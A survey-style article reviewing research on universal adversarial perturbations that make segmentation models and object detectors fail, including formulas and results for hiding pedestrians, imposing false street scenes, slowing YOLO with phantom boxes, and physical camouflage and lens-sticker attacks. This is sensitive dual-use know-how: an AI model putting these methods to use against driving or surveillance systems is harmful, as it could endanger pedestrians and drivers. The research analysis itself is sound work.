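# Universal adversarial perturbations against image segmentation and object detection

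## Before 2017: universal perturbations, and why segmentation seemed harder to attack

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes a vision model fail on most images when added to them. The attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, without needing to know anything about the images the model will later process. An image-specific perturbation works only on the image it was computed for.

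Researchers first found universal perturbations for classifiers, which give a whole image one label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road or person to every pixel. Automated driving, surveillance and robotics all use such models. In 2026, *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* attacked a promptable model, which segments whatever a user indicates with a point, a box or words, and *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* attacked models that segment objects in video.

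### Adversarial perturbations and the limit ε

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would change its label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. This property, called transfer, allows black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target's internals, unlike in white-box attacks.

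A digital colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation limit, ε, is the most that any of these values may change. At ε = 10 the largest change is 10/255, or just under 4% of the range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) keeps ε at 16 or below because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes ε = 10 as a popular choice for universal perturbations. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once, about 1.57 million in an image of 1024 × 512 pixels.

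*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes much of the attacks' success to the number of input values. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. With n input values and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. A larger image raises n while ε stays the same, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. With random noise, the contributions mostly cancel.

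Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They used the gradient of the loss to find the right direction for each colour value. The loss measures how far the model's output is from a given label, and its gradient gives how the loss would change if each colour value rose slightly. Their method takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss for the true label.

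Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones, and they also turned the method around, so that the attacker could choose the wrong answer. Later attacks on segmentation reuse this update. For an image x, a model f and a desired false output t, with δ<sub>k</sub> as the perturbation after k rounds and g<sub>k</sub> as the gradient at that point, it reads:

$$\delta_0 = 0, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x J\big(f(x+\delta_k),\, t\big), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \min\big(\varepsilon,\ \max(-\varepsilon,\ \delta_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k))\big)$$

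In each round, the attacker runs the model on the perturbed image and computes the loss J against the false output. The attacker then moves each colour value by α in the direction that lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size. Finally, the min and max in the formula clip any entry that has passed ε or −ε back to that limit. With ε = 10, for example, an entry of 11 becomes 10. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and ran about 12 rounds at ε = 10.

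These attacks are digital, meaning that they alter the image data directly. A physical attack alters the camera or objects in the world. Kurakin and colleagues moved towards physical attacks by printing adversarial images and photographing them with a phone. The classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of the photographs. But each printout reproduced an entire altered image, and an attacker can't alter everything in front of a moving car. The attacker also wouldn't know in advance which images the car's camera would capture, which is one reason to want a universal perturbation.

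### The first universal perturbation

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern v, no larger than a fixed limit, that changes a classifier's predicted label when added to most natural images. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It does not depend on the true label, so an image that the model had already misclassified also counts if its predicted label changes.

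Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. It adds the current v to each image and checks whether the model's label changes. If it doesn't, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, where the model's label switches. It adds this correction to v, then shrinks v back within the limit. Because a correction for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, the algorithm makes several passes through the set, until the fooling ratio on it is high enough.

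ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A pattern computed from 10,000 of its training images, with a limit of 10, changed the label of 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images on the network VGG-F. On five other networks, the figure was between 78% and 93%. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images.

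Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues investigated why one pattern works on so many photographs. They collected the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random pattern drawn from the 100 strongest directions fooled one network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random pattern of the same overall length and 85% for the computed universal perturbation. This suggests that the decision boundaries near different photographs run partly parallel, so one perturbation can cross many of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a second explanation, in which the pattern carries recognisable features of its own and the photograph acts as noise. In 2021, they considered research on why universal perturbations work to be at an early stage.

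The method did not let the attacker choose the false label, and in practice most images received one of a few dominant labels. It was also slow because it processed one image at a time. Later methods that update the pattern directly with the gradient were stronger, raising the fooling ratio on the network VGG-16 from 78.3% to 97.4% in figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues. Further training on perturbed images offered little protection. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F this way, a new pattern computed for it still fooled it on 76.2% of images.

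### What segmentation models and detectors output

A classifier makes one prediction per image that an attack can change, whereas a segmentation model makes one per pixel, or 524,288 for a 1024 × 512 image. The early attacks targeted a design from *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014). The paper converted a classifier to produce a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single label, and added layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Each pixel then takes the class with the highest score.

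The usual measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their union. Suppose a model labels 80 pixels as person, the image contains 100 person pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both groups. The union has 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5, even though three quarters of the predicted pixels are correct. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU.

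An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) produces these boxes in two stages. It starts with nine candidate boxes of fixed sizes and shapes at every position of a regular grid, or about 20,000 candidates for an image of 1000 × 600 pixels. In the first stage, a network scores how likely each candidate is to contain any object and adjusts its edges. The resulting boxes are called region proposals, and many of them cover the same object.

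Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also places it at this point in the sequence. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the next best remaining box. A threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. In the standard setting, the second stage takes the best 300, assigns each a class and refines its position. Another round of NMS then removes duplicates from the final boxes.

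Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps a real object of that class enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. For each class, they rank the detections by confidence and compute, at each real object found, the share of detections so far that are correct. If an image set holds two pedestrians and the ranked detections are correct, wrong, correct, those shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their mean, the average precision, is about 0.83. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation. The mAP is the mean over classes, and both missed objects and false alarms lower it.

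### The image-specific attacks of early 2017

In March 2017 two groups showed that image-specific perturbations defeat these models too. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to hide people in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They took the model's own segmentation of an image and gave every person pixel the class of the nearest pixel that was not a person, so that road or pavement replaced the people. This target is dynamic because it changes with each image, whereas a static target is one fixed false segmentation that the attacker wants for every image. Fischer and colleagues then ran the sign-gradient update towards the dynamic target.

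At ε of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of the pixels the model had labeled as person and preserved its predictions for over 97% of the other pixels. Both figures are measured against the model's predictions before the attack rather than the true scene, and because they count pixels, they don't show how many whole pedestrians vanished. When Fischer and colleagues confined the perturbation to the people, it still hid a majority of person pixels if it was strong enough, so much of the effect came from changes on the body.

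Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked both kinds of model with one method. They treated each pixel or region proposal as a separate classification and assigned it a wrong class. At each step, their algorithm adds up the gradients of only the items the model still classifies correctly, and changes the image by at most half a unit per colour value. It runs for up to 200 steps on segmentation and 150 on detection.

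Detectors posed an extra difficulty because perturbing the image also changes the proposals, and the detector may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, which increased the number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000. Almost any new proposal then lay close to one that the attack had already targeted.

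| Model | Measure | Clean images | Attacked | Perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, AlexNet base | mIoU | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
| Segmentation, VGG base | mIoU | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet base | mAP | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG base | mAP | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |

The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, keeping the size of every change but destroying the arrangement. The shuffled perturbations did almost no damage. The unshuffled ones transferred unevenly between detectors. Perturbations computed on the ZFNet detector cut the mAP of a second ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%, but lowered that of the VGG detector only from 69.14% to 66.01%.

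### Why a universal version seemed doubtful

Both attacks computed a new perturbation for each image, which left open whether a single perturbation could work for all images. Metzen and colleagues gave a reason to doubt it. The output for each pixel depends on a wide window of the image, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels largely overlap. An attacker therefore cannot perturb the image to change one pixel's label without also affecting the outputs for the pixels around it.

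In the basic VGG model that Long and colleagues describe, each output on the coarse grid depends on a window 404 pixels across, and neighbouring outputs lie 32 pixels apart, so two adjacent windows share 372 of their 404 columns. Away from the image's edges, a single pixel falls inside roughly 160 windows. Raising a colour value to help turn one output from person to road may therefore push another output away from car when the attacker wants to leave it unchanged. Metzen and colleagues describe this as competition between target pixels, whose gradients can point in opposite directions. This conflict does not arise in an attack on a classifier's single label.

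For a single image, the attacker can adjust about 1.57 million values to change 524,288 labels, which leaves enough freedom to resolve such conflicts. A universal perturbation has the same number of values but must work for every image, and 1,000 training images have more than 500 million labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed to change at most 10,000 labels, one per training image, with roughly 150,000 values, and any wrong label was enough. An attacker who wants to erase pedestrians and keep the rest of the street needs particular labels in particular places, and the pedestrians are in different places in each image.

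This count overstates the difficulty of the task. Neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same class, and their outputs tend to change together because their windows overlap, so a change to the image that helps fool the network at one pixel often helps at the next. The shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found in classifiers also gave some reason to expect success, since segmentation networks of the time were converted classifiers. The overlap argument made a universal perturbation for segmentation surprising but did not rule it out, and Metzen and colleagues presented the argument in the same paper that reported finding one.

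## 2017: one noise pattern that imposes a false street scene or hides pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues computed two kinds of universal perturbation for a model that segments street scenes. One kind makes the model output nearly the same false scene for any input image. The other removes the pedestrians from each segmentation and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

### Static and dynamic targets

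The static target suits attacks on fixed surveillance cameras. The attacker saves the model's segmentation of the scene at a quiet moment and makes it the target for every later frame. Metzen and colleagues give the example of a jewellery shop robbery, where the output would still show the empty background instead of the burglars.

On a moving car, a fixed false scene would soon stop matching the view. An attacker who wants to deceive an emergency braking system therefore needs the dynamic target, which is the model's own segmentation of each image with the pedestrians removed. The rest of the segmentation should stay the same so that a person monitoring the system sees roughly the output they expect.

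The attacker fills the gaps as Fischer and colleagues did, giving each pixel the label of the nearest pixel that is not a person. Suppose the model labels a strip of five pixels road, road, person, person, pavement. The third pixel is closer to road and the fourth is closer to pavement, so the target for the strip is road, road, road, pavement, pavement. In a full image, the rule uses straight-line distance.

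The attacker builds these targets from the model's predictions, so they can compute the perturbation from any unlabelled street footage they can run the model on.

### The loss

The loss at each pixel is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the attacker's chosen class. It is large when p is small and falls to zero as p approaches 1. For the static target, Metzen and colleagues averaged this loss over all 524,288 pixels.

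For the dynamic target, a plain average gives the pedestrians too little influence. If they cover 1% of an image, the other 99% of the pixels dominate the average, and the attack mostly preserves the background. The dynamic attack therefore uses a weight ω between 0 and 1:

$$J_\omega = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega \sum_{i \in P} \ell_i \;+\; (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in B} \ell_i\Big)$$

Here N is the number of pixels, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss at pixel i, P is the set of pixels that the model labelled person in the clean image, and B is the set of all other pixels. At ω = 0.5 every pixel counts equally. At ω = 0.9999 a pedestrian pixel counts 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999 times as much as a background pixel. In the image with 1% pedestrians, the pedestrian pixels together then have about 100 times the total weight of the background.

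Another drawback of cross-entropy is that it keeps falling after a pixel already has the class the attacker wants. Raising the predicted probability of that class from 0.75 to 0.99 lowers the loss at that pixel from 0.29 to 0.01. The gradient therefore favours changes that make the model more certain about such pixels, and because receptive fields overlap, these changes can make it harder to switch nearby pixels to the target class. Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero wherever the model predicts the target class with a confidence above 0.75, so that the gradient comes only from pixels that are still wrong or are right with lower confidence.

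### One pattern for all images

To make the perturbation universal, the attacker averages the gradient over m training images before taking its sign. With δ<sub>k</sub> as the pattern after k rounds, x<sub>j</sub> as a training image and t<sub>j</sub> as its target, the update is:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x J_\omega\big(f(x_j+\delta_k),\, t_j\big)\Big)\Big)$$

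This is the sign-gradient update for a single image, still clipped to ±ε, except that the gradient is averaged over the images before its sign is taken. Each colour value of the pattern moves by α = 1 in the direction that lowers the average loss, even if this raises the loss on some images.

Metzen and colleagues ran 60 rounds over 2,975 training images, which takes 178,500 gradient computations before the attack begins. During the attack, the attacker only adds the finished pattern to each new image, without running the model or working out a target, so the attack can keep up with live video.

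A pattern as large as the image has about 1.57 million adjustable values, enough to fit peculiarities of the training images that don't recur in new ones. To limit this overfitting, Metzen and colleagues computed a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. A 512 × 512 pixel tile fits twice into a 1024 × 512 image, which halves the number of values to 786,432. Each value acts at two places in every image, and the update averages the gradient over both places and all the images.

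### Imposing a false scene

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a version of Long and colleagues' design that sharpens coarse class scores with finer detail from earlier layers. They trained it on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels, and it reached a mIoU of 64.8% on the 500 validation images. They computed the perturbations on training images and tested them on the validation images. The static attack used all the training images and a full-size pattern without tiles. The dynamic attack used the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians, a tile of 512 × 512 pixels and ω = 0.9999.

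| Measure | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: pixels matching the false scene | Training | 60.9% | 82.0% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| | Validation | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Dynamic: pedestrian pixels hidden | Training | 40% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Validation | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Dynamic: background pixels kept | Training | 95% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
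| | Validation | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so the static target was the segmentation of an arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach, unrelated to the scenes in the other images. At ε = 10, the model predicted the target's class at 91.0% of the pixels in images that weren't used to compute the noise. A person looking at the perturbed image still clearly sees the original street.

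The static results on training and validation images are almost equal, so overfitting hardly mattered. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set and the consistent target. Each part of the pattern has to produce the same classes in every image, so the roughly 1.56 billion training labels are far from independent constraints.

Some of the match would occur without any attack. Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top, and Maag and Fischer (2023) pointed out in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* that the true and false scenes coincide in such areas. Metzen and colleagues gave no figure for unperturbed images, so it is unclear how much of the 60.9% match at ε = 2 came from the perturbation. This overlap is a much less plausible explanation for the 91% match at ε = 10. Even if the two scenes agreed on half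 of their pixels, at least 82% of the other half would have had to switch to the false class.

A different method soon gave nearly the same result. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes an attack on FCN-8s with the same target, in which a trained neural network generates the pattern. At ε = 10, its universal pattern matched the false scene on 92.1% of validation pixels, while patterns generated for each image separately reached 96.3%. Requiring one pattern to work on every image lowered the match by about 4 percentage points at ε = 10 and by 7.5 points at ε = 5.

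### What the static pattern looks like

The static perturbation resembles a faint drawing of the false scene. It consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings or fences, and a viewer can fairly easily make out the layout of the target street. When Metzen and colleagues ran the model on the pattern alone, without a photograph, the resulting segmentation strongly resembled the target.

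They conjectured that the attack exploits the ability of vision models to respond to shapes at low contrast, which engineers usually want because a model should recognise a building in fog as well as in sunshine. Faint building-like edges in the perturbation might then affect the output more than the high-contrast structures in the photograph. The paper did not test this idea, but it is compatible with the account of classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), in which the photograph acts as noise on top of the pattern's features.

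Neither account easily explains the dynamic attack. A pattern that erases pedestrians can't be a picture of the desired scene, because the streets differ from image to image and the attacker wants to leave each one otherwise unchanged.

### Hiding pedestrians

At ε = 10, the dynamic attack hid 92% of pedestrian pixels on the validation images and kept 86% of the background. A pixel counts as hidden if the model classifies it as person in the clean image and as any other class in the perturbed one. This includes pixels that change from person to car, for which a braking system might still stop. The figures again count pixels rather than people, so the remaining 8% could be a few fully visible pedestrians or fragments of many.

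The 14% of background pixels that changed class come to roughly 70,000 per image. Here the universal attack did much worse than the image-specific version that Metzen and colleagues ran for comparison, which achieved both aims almost perfectly.

The training results help explain the failures. With ε at 2 or 5, the attack missed some pedestrian pixels even on the images used to compute it, so the limit was too tight. At ε = 10, it hid every pedestrian pixel in those images, and the misses on new images were mostly due to overfitting. Doubling ε to 20 preserved the background slightly better but hid only one percentage point more of the pedestrian pixels.

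The weight ω sets the balance between the two aims, as these validation results at ε = 10 show:

| | Unweighted | ω = 0.9 | ω = 0.99 | ω = 0.999 | ω = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Background pixels kept | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The first increase hides another 29 percentage points of pedestrian pixels and alters another 2 points of the background. The last increase, from 0.999 to 0.9999, hides only 4 more points of pedestrian pixels and alters 3 more points of the background. Because the background is so much larger, in an image with 1% pedestrians this last increase hides about 210 more pedestrian pixels but alters about 15,600 more background pixels.

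Metzen and colleagues also varied the tile size and used between 100 and 1,700 training images. In every combination, the attack hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in the training images. In new images, it hid more of them when the training set was larger or the tile was smaller, as expected if overfitting caused the misses. The number of images matters to an attacker who has to query someone else's model, since more queries may cost money or attract attention.

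Smaller tiles also did more damage to the background. This happened on the training images too, so overfitting doesn't explain it. Metzen and colleagues suspected that the pattern had too little freedom or that the optimisation was not good enough, and expected better methods to improve the result.

### Transfer to other images and another network

Metzen and colleagues added the Cityscapes patterns, unchanged, to images from CamVid, another dataset of driving scenes. The static pattern turned 78% of pixels into the target class, compared with 91.0% on Cityscapes. The dynamic pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background, down from 92% and 86% on Cityscapes. An attacker therefore doesn't need footage from the place where the attack will happen, although the static pattern's 13-point drop is larger than the "small decrease" the paper describes.

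Changing the network made a much bigger difference. Adding the static pattern computed on FCN-8s to images for PSPNet, a more accurate segmentation network, lowered the IoU between PSPNet's output and the true scene from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the output also failed to match the false scene the attacker had chosen, with an IoU of only 9.5%.

An attacker without access to the target model can therefore cause a failure much more easily than control it. A ruined segmentation is dangerous in a moving car, but it is easier to notice than a plausible street with the pedestrians missing. The paper reports no test of the dynamic pattern on PSPNet, so it does not show whether an attacker could hide pedestrians from a model they had never been able to run.

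### Limits of the 2017 attack

The attacker must control the colour of every pixel in the digital image, down to single units. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not directly allow an attack in the physical world, and that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on an automated driving or surveillance system. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described noise spread over the whole image as difficult to apply.

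The 2017 experiments also tested only the segmentation. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) wrote in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that hiding nearby pedestrians might make it possible to deceive an emergency braking system, but the 2017 tests did not include one. The segmentation model also had not been trained to resist attacks.

Metzen and colleagues thought that a person looking closely at the dynamic results would probably become suspicious, because the segmentation looked patchy. Maag and Fischer measured the entropy of the model's output at each pixel, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes, and found higher values in the attacked regions. A detector trained on a different attack was up to 96.89% accurate at distinguishing clean images from images with hidden pedestrians. However, their perturbations used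 an ε of 25.5, compared with 10 in the main 2017 experiments. They also assumed that the attacker did not know the detector, and an attacker who did could try to keep the entropy low.

Metzen and colleagues computed their perturbations on one network, tried them on one other, and called for tests of other network designs. In November 2017, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* made a broader comparison and reported that networks that process an image at several scales resist a number of attacks better.

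## 2018 to 2022: object detectors, physical patterns and a first defence

After the 2017 attacks on segmentation, researchers computed universal perturbations for object detectors. A detector selects the few boxes it outputs per image from thousands of candidates, and an object is still detected if just one of its candidates survives. An attacker can target the region proposals, early in the process, or the confidence scores of the final boxes, later on.

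### Universal noise that hides objects

*G-UAP* (2019) uses a single pattern to make the proposal stage of a detector such as Faster R-CNN mistake objects for background, which leaves the next stage with few useful boxes to classify. Unlike the earlier attack by Xie and colleagues, which assigned a wrong class to every proposal, it needs no false labels, and the attacker doesn't have to know how many objects an image contains. It lowered the accuracy of three detectors on two datasets.

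Li, Zhang and Huang (2021), in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, attacked the final output instead. Their method, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), looks for a pattern that leaves the detector with nothing to report in most images. Like the first universal attack on classifiers, it goes through the training images one at a time and adds a correction for each. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a simplified version. For an image x<sub>i</sub> and the current pattern v, it chooses the correction v<sub>i</sub> that minimises

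$$\sum_{r \in R} P(r \mid x_i + v + v_i) \;+\; \lVert v + v_i \rVert$$

R is the set of boxes that the detector still reports on the perturbed image, and P is the detector's confidence in the most likely class for each box. The sum falls as this confidence falls, while the second term keeps the pattern small. The original objective also rewarded a higher probability for the class "background", but Teli and Oh dropped this part because not every detector outputs such a class.

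*G-UAP* and another universal attack, which computes its pattern on classifiers, date from 2019, two years before the journal volume in which the U-DOS paper appeared. The publication dates therefore don't support Teli and Oh's description of U-DOS as the first universal attack on detectors. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) also describes its attack as universal, but in the sense that it targets the proposal stage because many kinds of model share it.

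### Which road objects are easiest to hide

Teli and Oh asked whether some road objects are easier to hide than others. They computed a separate pattern for each of five classes on a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They kept only images in which the detector found at least one object of the class before the attack, so objects it would have missed anyway were less likely to inflate the results.

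As the perturbation limit rose, people were the hardest class to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. Patterns too faint to notice made the detector miss every class except people in most images.

The order below first place is less certain. When Teli and Oh increased the number of rounds of computation instead of the limit, stop signs moved from last place to second on one measure and to fourth on the other. The measures are the share of images in which the detector finds at least one object of the class and the average number it finds per image. Both also favour classes that appear in groups, so a crowd scores as more resistant than a lone stop sign even if each person is just as easy to hide.

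The amount of training data may matter too. The detector's training set had 64,115 samples for people and 1,734 for stop signs, and the ranking of classes by perturbation limit follows the sample counts, except that trucks and traffic lights swap places. Teli and Oh did not test any explanation.

### Noise computed on classifiers

An attacker may not need a detector to compute the pattern. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Universal Perturbation Generator for Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors*, trained a network to generate universal perturbations for classifiers and then used them on detectors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, extended the test from 40 images to two full benchmarks. They stretched or tiled each pattern to fit the larger images.

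At a limit of 20, the best pattern cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 69.5% to 24.1% and that of YOLOv3 from 40.9% to 10%. YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of fast detectors that predict boxes and classes in a single stage, without separate region proposals, so the same noise damaged two quite different designs.

It is less clear how much of this damage depended on what the generator had learned. One type of generator caused the same drop in mAP whether it was trained on 10 classes of photographs or all 1,000, and changing the classifier it was trained against made almost no difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspected that the generator's architecture was responsible. They did not report a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much any strong pattern harms these detectors.

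### Slowing a detector down

A universal perturbation can also slow a detector down, as Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues showed with YOLO in *Phantom Sponges* (2022). YOLO's neural network does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes longer when more boxes reach it. Before NMS, the detector discards candidates with a confidence below 0.25, which normally leaves about 80 boxes in a driving image. The attack fills the image with false "phantom" objects so that thousands of boxes pass this threshold.

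The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first term sums how far the discarded candidates fall below the confidence threshold and divides by the total number of candidates. Reducing this term pushes more boxes into NMS. The second term is the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer in each round and runs longer. The third term helps preserve detections of the real objects. For each object detected in the clean image, it takes 1 minus the highest IoU with any final box in the perturbed image, which is zero if the detector still outputs exactly the same box.

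In the worst case, no two boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete either. With n boxes, the first round compares the top box with n − 1 others, the second round makes n − 2 comparisons, and so on. The total is

$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For n = 19,200 this gives 184,310,400 comparisons. The growth is quadratic, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues describe it, because the comparisons in each round are added, not multiplied. Doubling the number of boxes therefore roughly quadruples the work. With factorial growth, 20 boxes would take more than two quintillion steps.

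The table shows two versions of the attack on YOLOv5, tested on 500 driving images that Shapira and colleagues had not used to compute the patterns. The comparison counts come from the formula above.

| | Clean images | Balanced attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes reaching NMS | 80 | 9,000 | 19,200 |
| Comparisons in the worst case | 3,160 | 40.5 million | 184.3 million |
| NMS time per image | 2.2 ms | 13 ms | 37.1 ms |
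| Original objects still found | 100% | 77% | 18% |

The balanced attack increased total processing time by 45%. It placed most phantoms near the sides of the image, because objects in driving scenes tend to appear in the middle. On a more varied set of photographs, the same settings sent only 3,000 boxes to NMS, because those images had no such predictable free space.

Shapira and colleagues used the strongest attack in their video test. On 15 driving clips, the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, cutting the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The paper describes this as a 251% increase, but the attacked video took about 2.5 times as long, an increase of roughly 150%. With the same attack settings, the detector found only 18% of the original objects in the driving images, so the 77% preserved by the balanced attack does not apply to this slowdown.

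At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre in the extra 37.5 ms. If the camera keeps supplying 40 frames per second, the system must skip frames or fall further behind. Shapira and colleagues point out that limiting the processing time would also lose frames, and that limiting the number of boxes could discard real objects. The risk to real objects may be smaller for this attack, because its loss gives no benefit for raising a phantom's confidence beyond the threshold. A limit that kept the most confident boxes would probably remove many phantoms first, although an attacker who knew about it could aim for higher confidence.

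Shapira and colleagues limited the overall length of the pattern (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) to 30 in the balanced attack and 70 in the strongest. These limits are not comparable with ε, because each covers hundreds of thousands of colour values together and so allows a much smaller typical change per value than an ε of 30 or 70 would.

A pattern computed on YOLOv5 barely changed the NMS times of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, but with it, YOLOv3 found only 10% of the original objects and YOLOv4 only 5%. A pattern computed on all three versions slowed all three, so an attacker can attack a system without knowing which of them it uses.

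### Patterns on clothes, cars and camera lenses

All of these attacks are digital, and an attacker who can alter a camera's data may have simpler ways to cause harm. Faint noise works poorly in physical attacks because printing, distance and lighting can easily wipe out small colour differences. Physical attacks therefore mostly use visible patterns, which cover only part of the image but change that part much more strongly.

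Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, designed patterns for clothing and car paint. "Universal" here means one design works on different people or cars. The design appears only on the object, and its position and shape in the image change as the object moves, unlike noise that an attacker adds unchanged to every image.

They first tested the patterns on simulated people in 20 virtual scenes, each seen by 18 cameras under three levels of light. Putting the patterns on eight areas of clothing and accessories cut the share of images in which a Faster R-CNN recognised a standing person from 98% to 7%. For a sitting person, whose pose hid some of the patterns, the share was 46%. Ordinary army camouflage made almost no difference.

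The patterns also worked on real people and cars. Volunteers wearing them walked towards a camera in different places, and the detector recognised them as people in 865 of 3,693 video frames, or 23%. With patterns on two cars photographed from 8 to 12 metres away, it recognised a car in 24% of the photographs, compared with 100% without them. The patterns worked less well in dim light, at a distance, at steep angles and when motion blurred them. They were also much less effective against some other detectors. In the virtual scenes, YOLOv3 still recognised 69% of walking people wearing a pattern computed for Faster R-CNN.

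These figures count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, the detector often still drew a box around the person but labelled it "dog", and a car might also brake for a dog.

A sticker on the camera lens comes closer to a universal perturbation, since it affects the same part of every image and the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues used such a sticker to try to hide stop signs while leaving other road objects visible. Its few blurred, half-transparent spots of colour blend with the scene behind them, so the exact change still varies from image to image.

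With the sticker on the lens, a YOLOv5 detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs it would otherwise have found, and 21.54% of other objects. Randomly placed and coloured spots made it miss 20.57% of stop signs and 19.27% of other objects. About half of the effect on stop signs therefore came from having spots on the lens, and the rest came from the optimised design. In most scenes, the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond.

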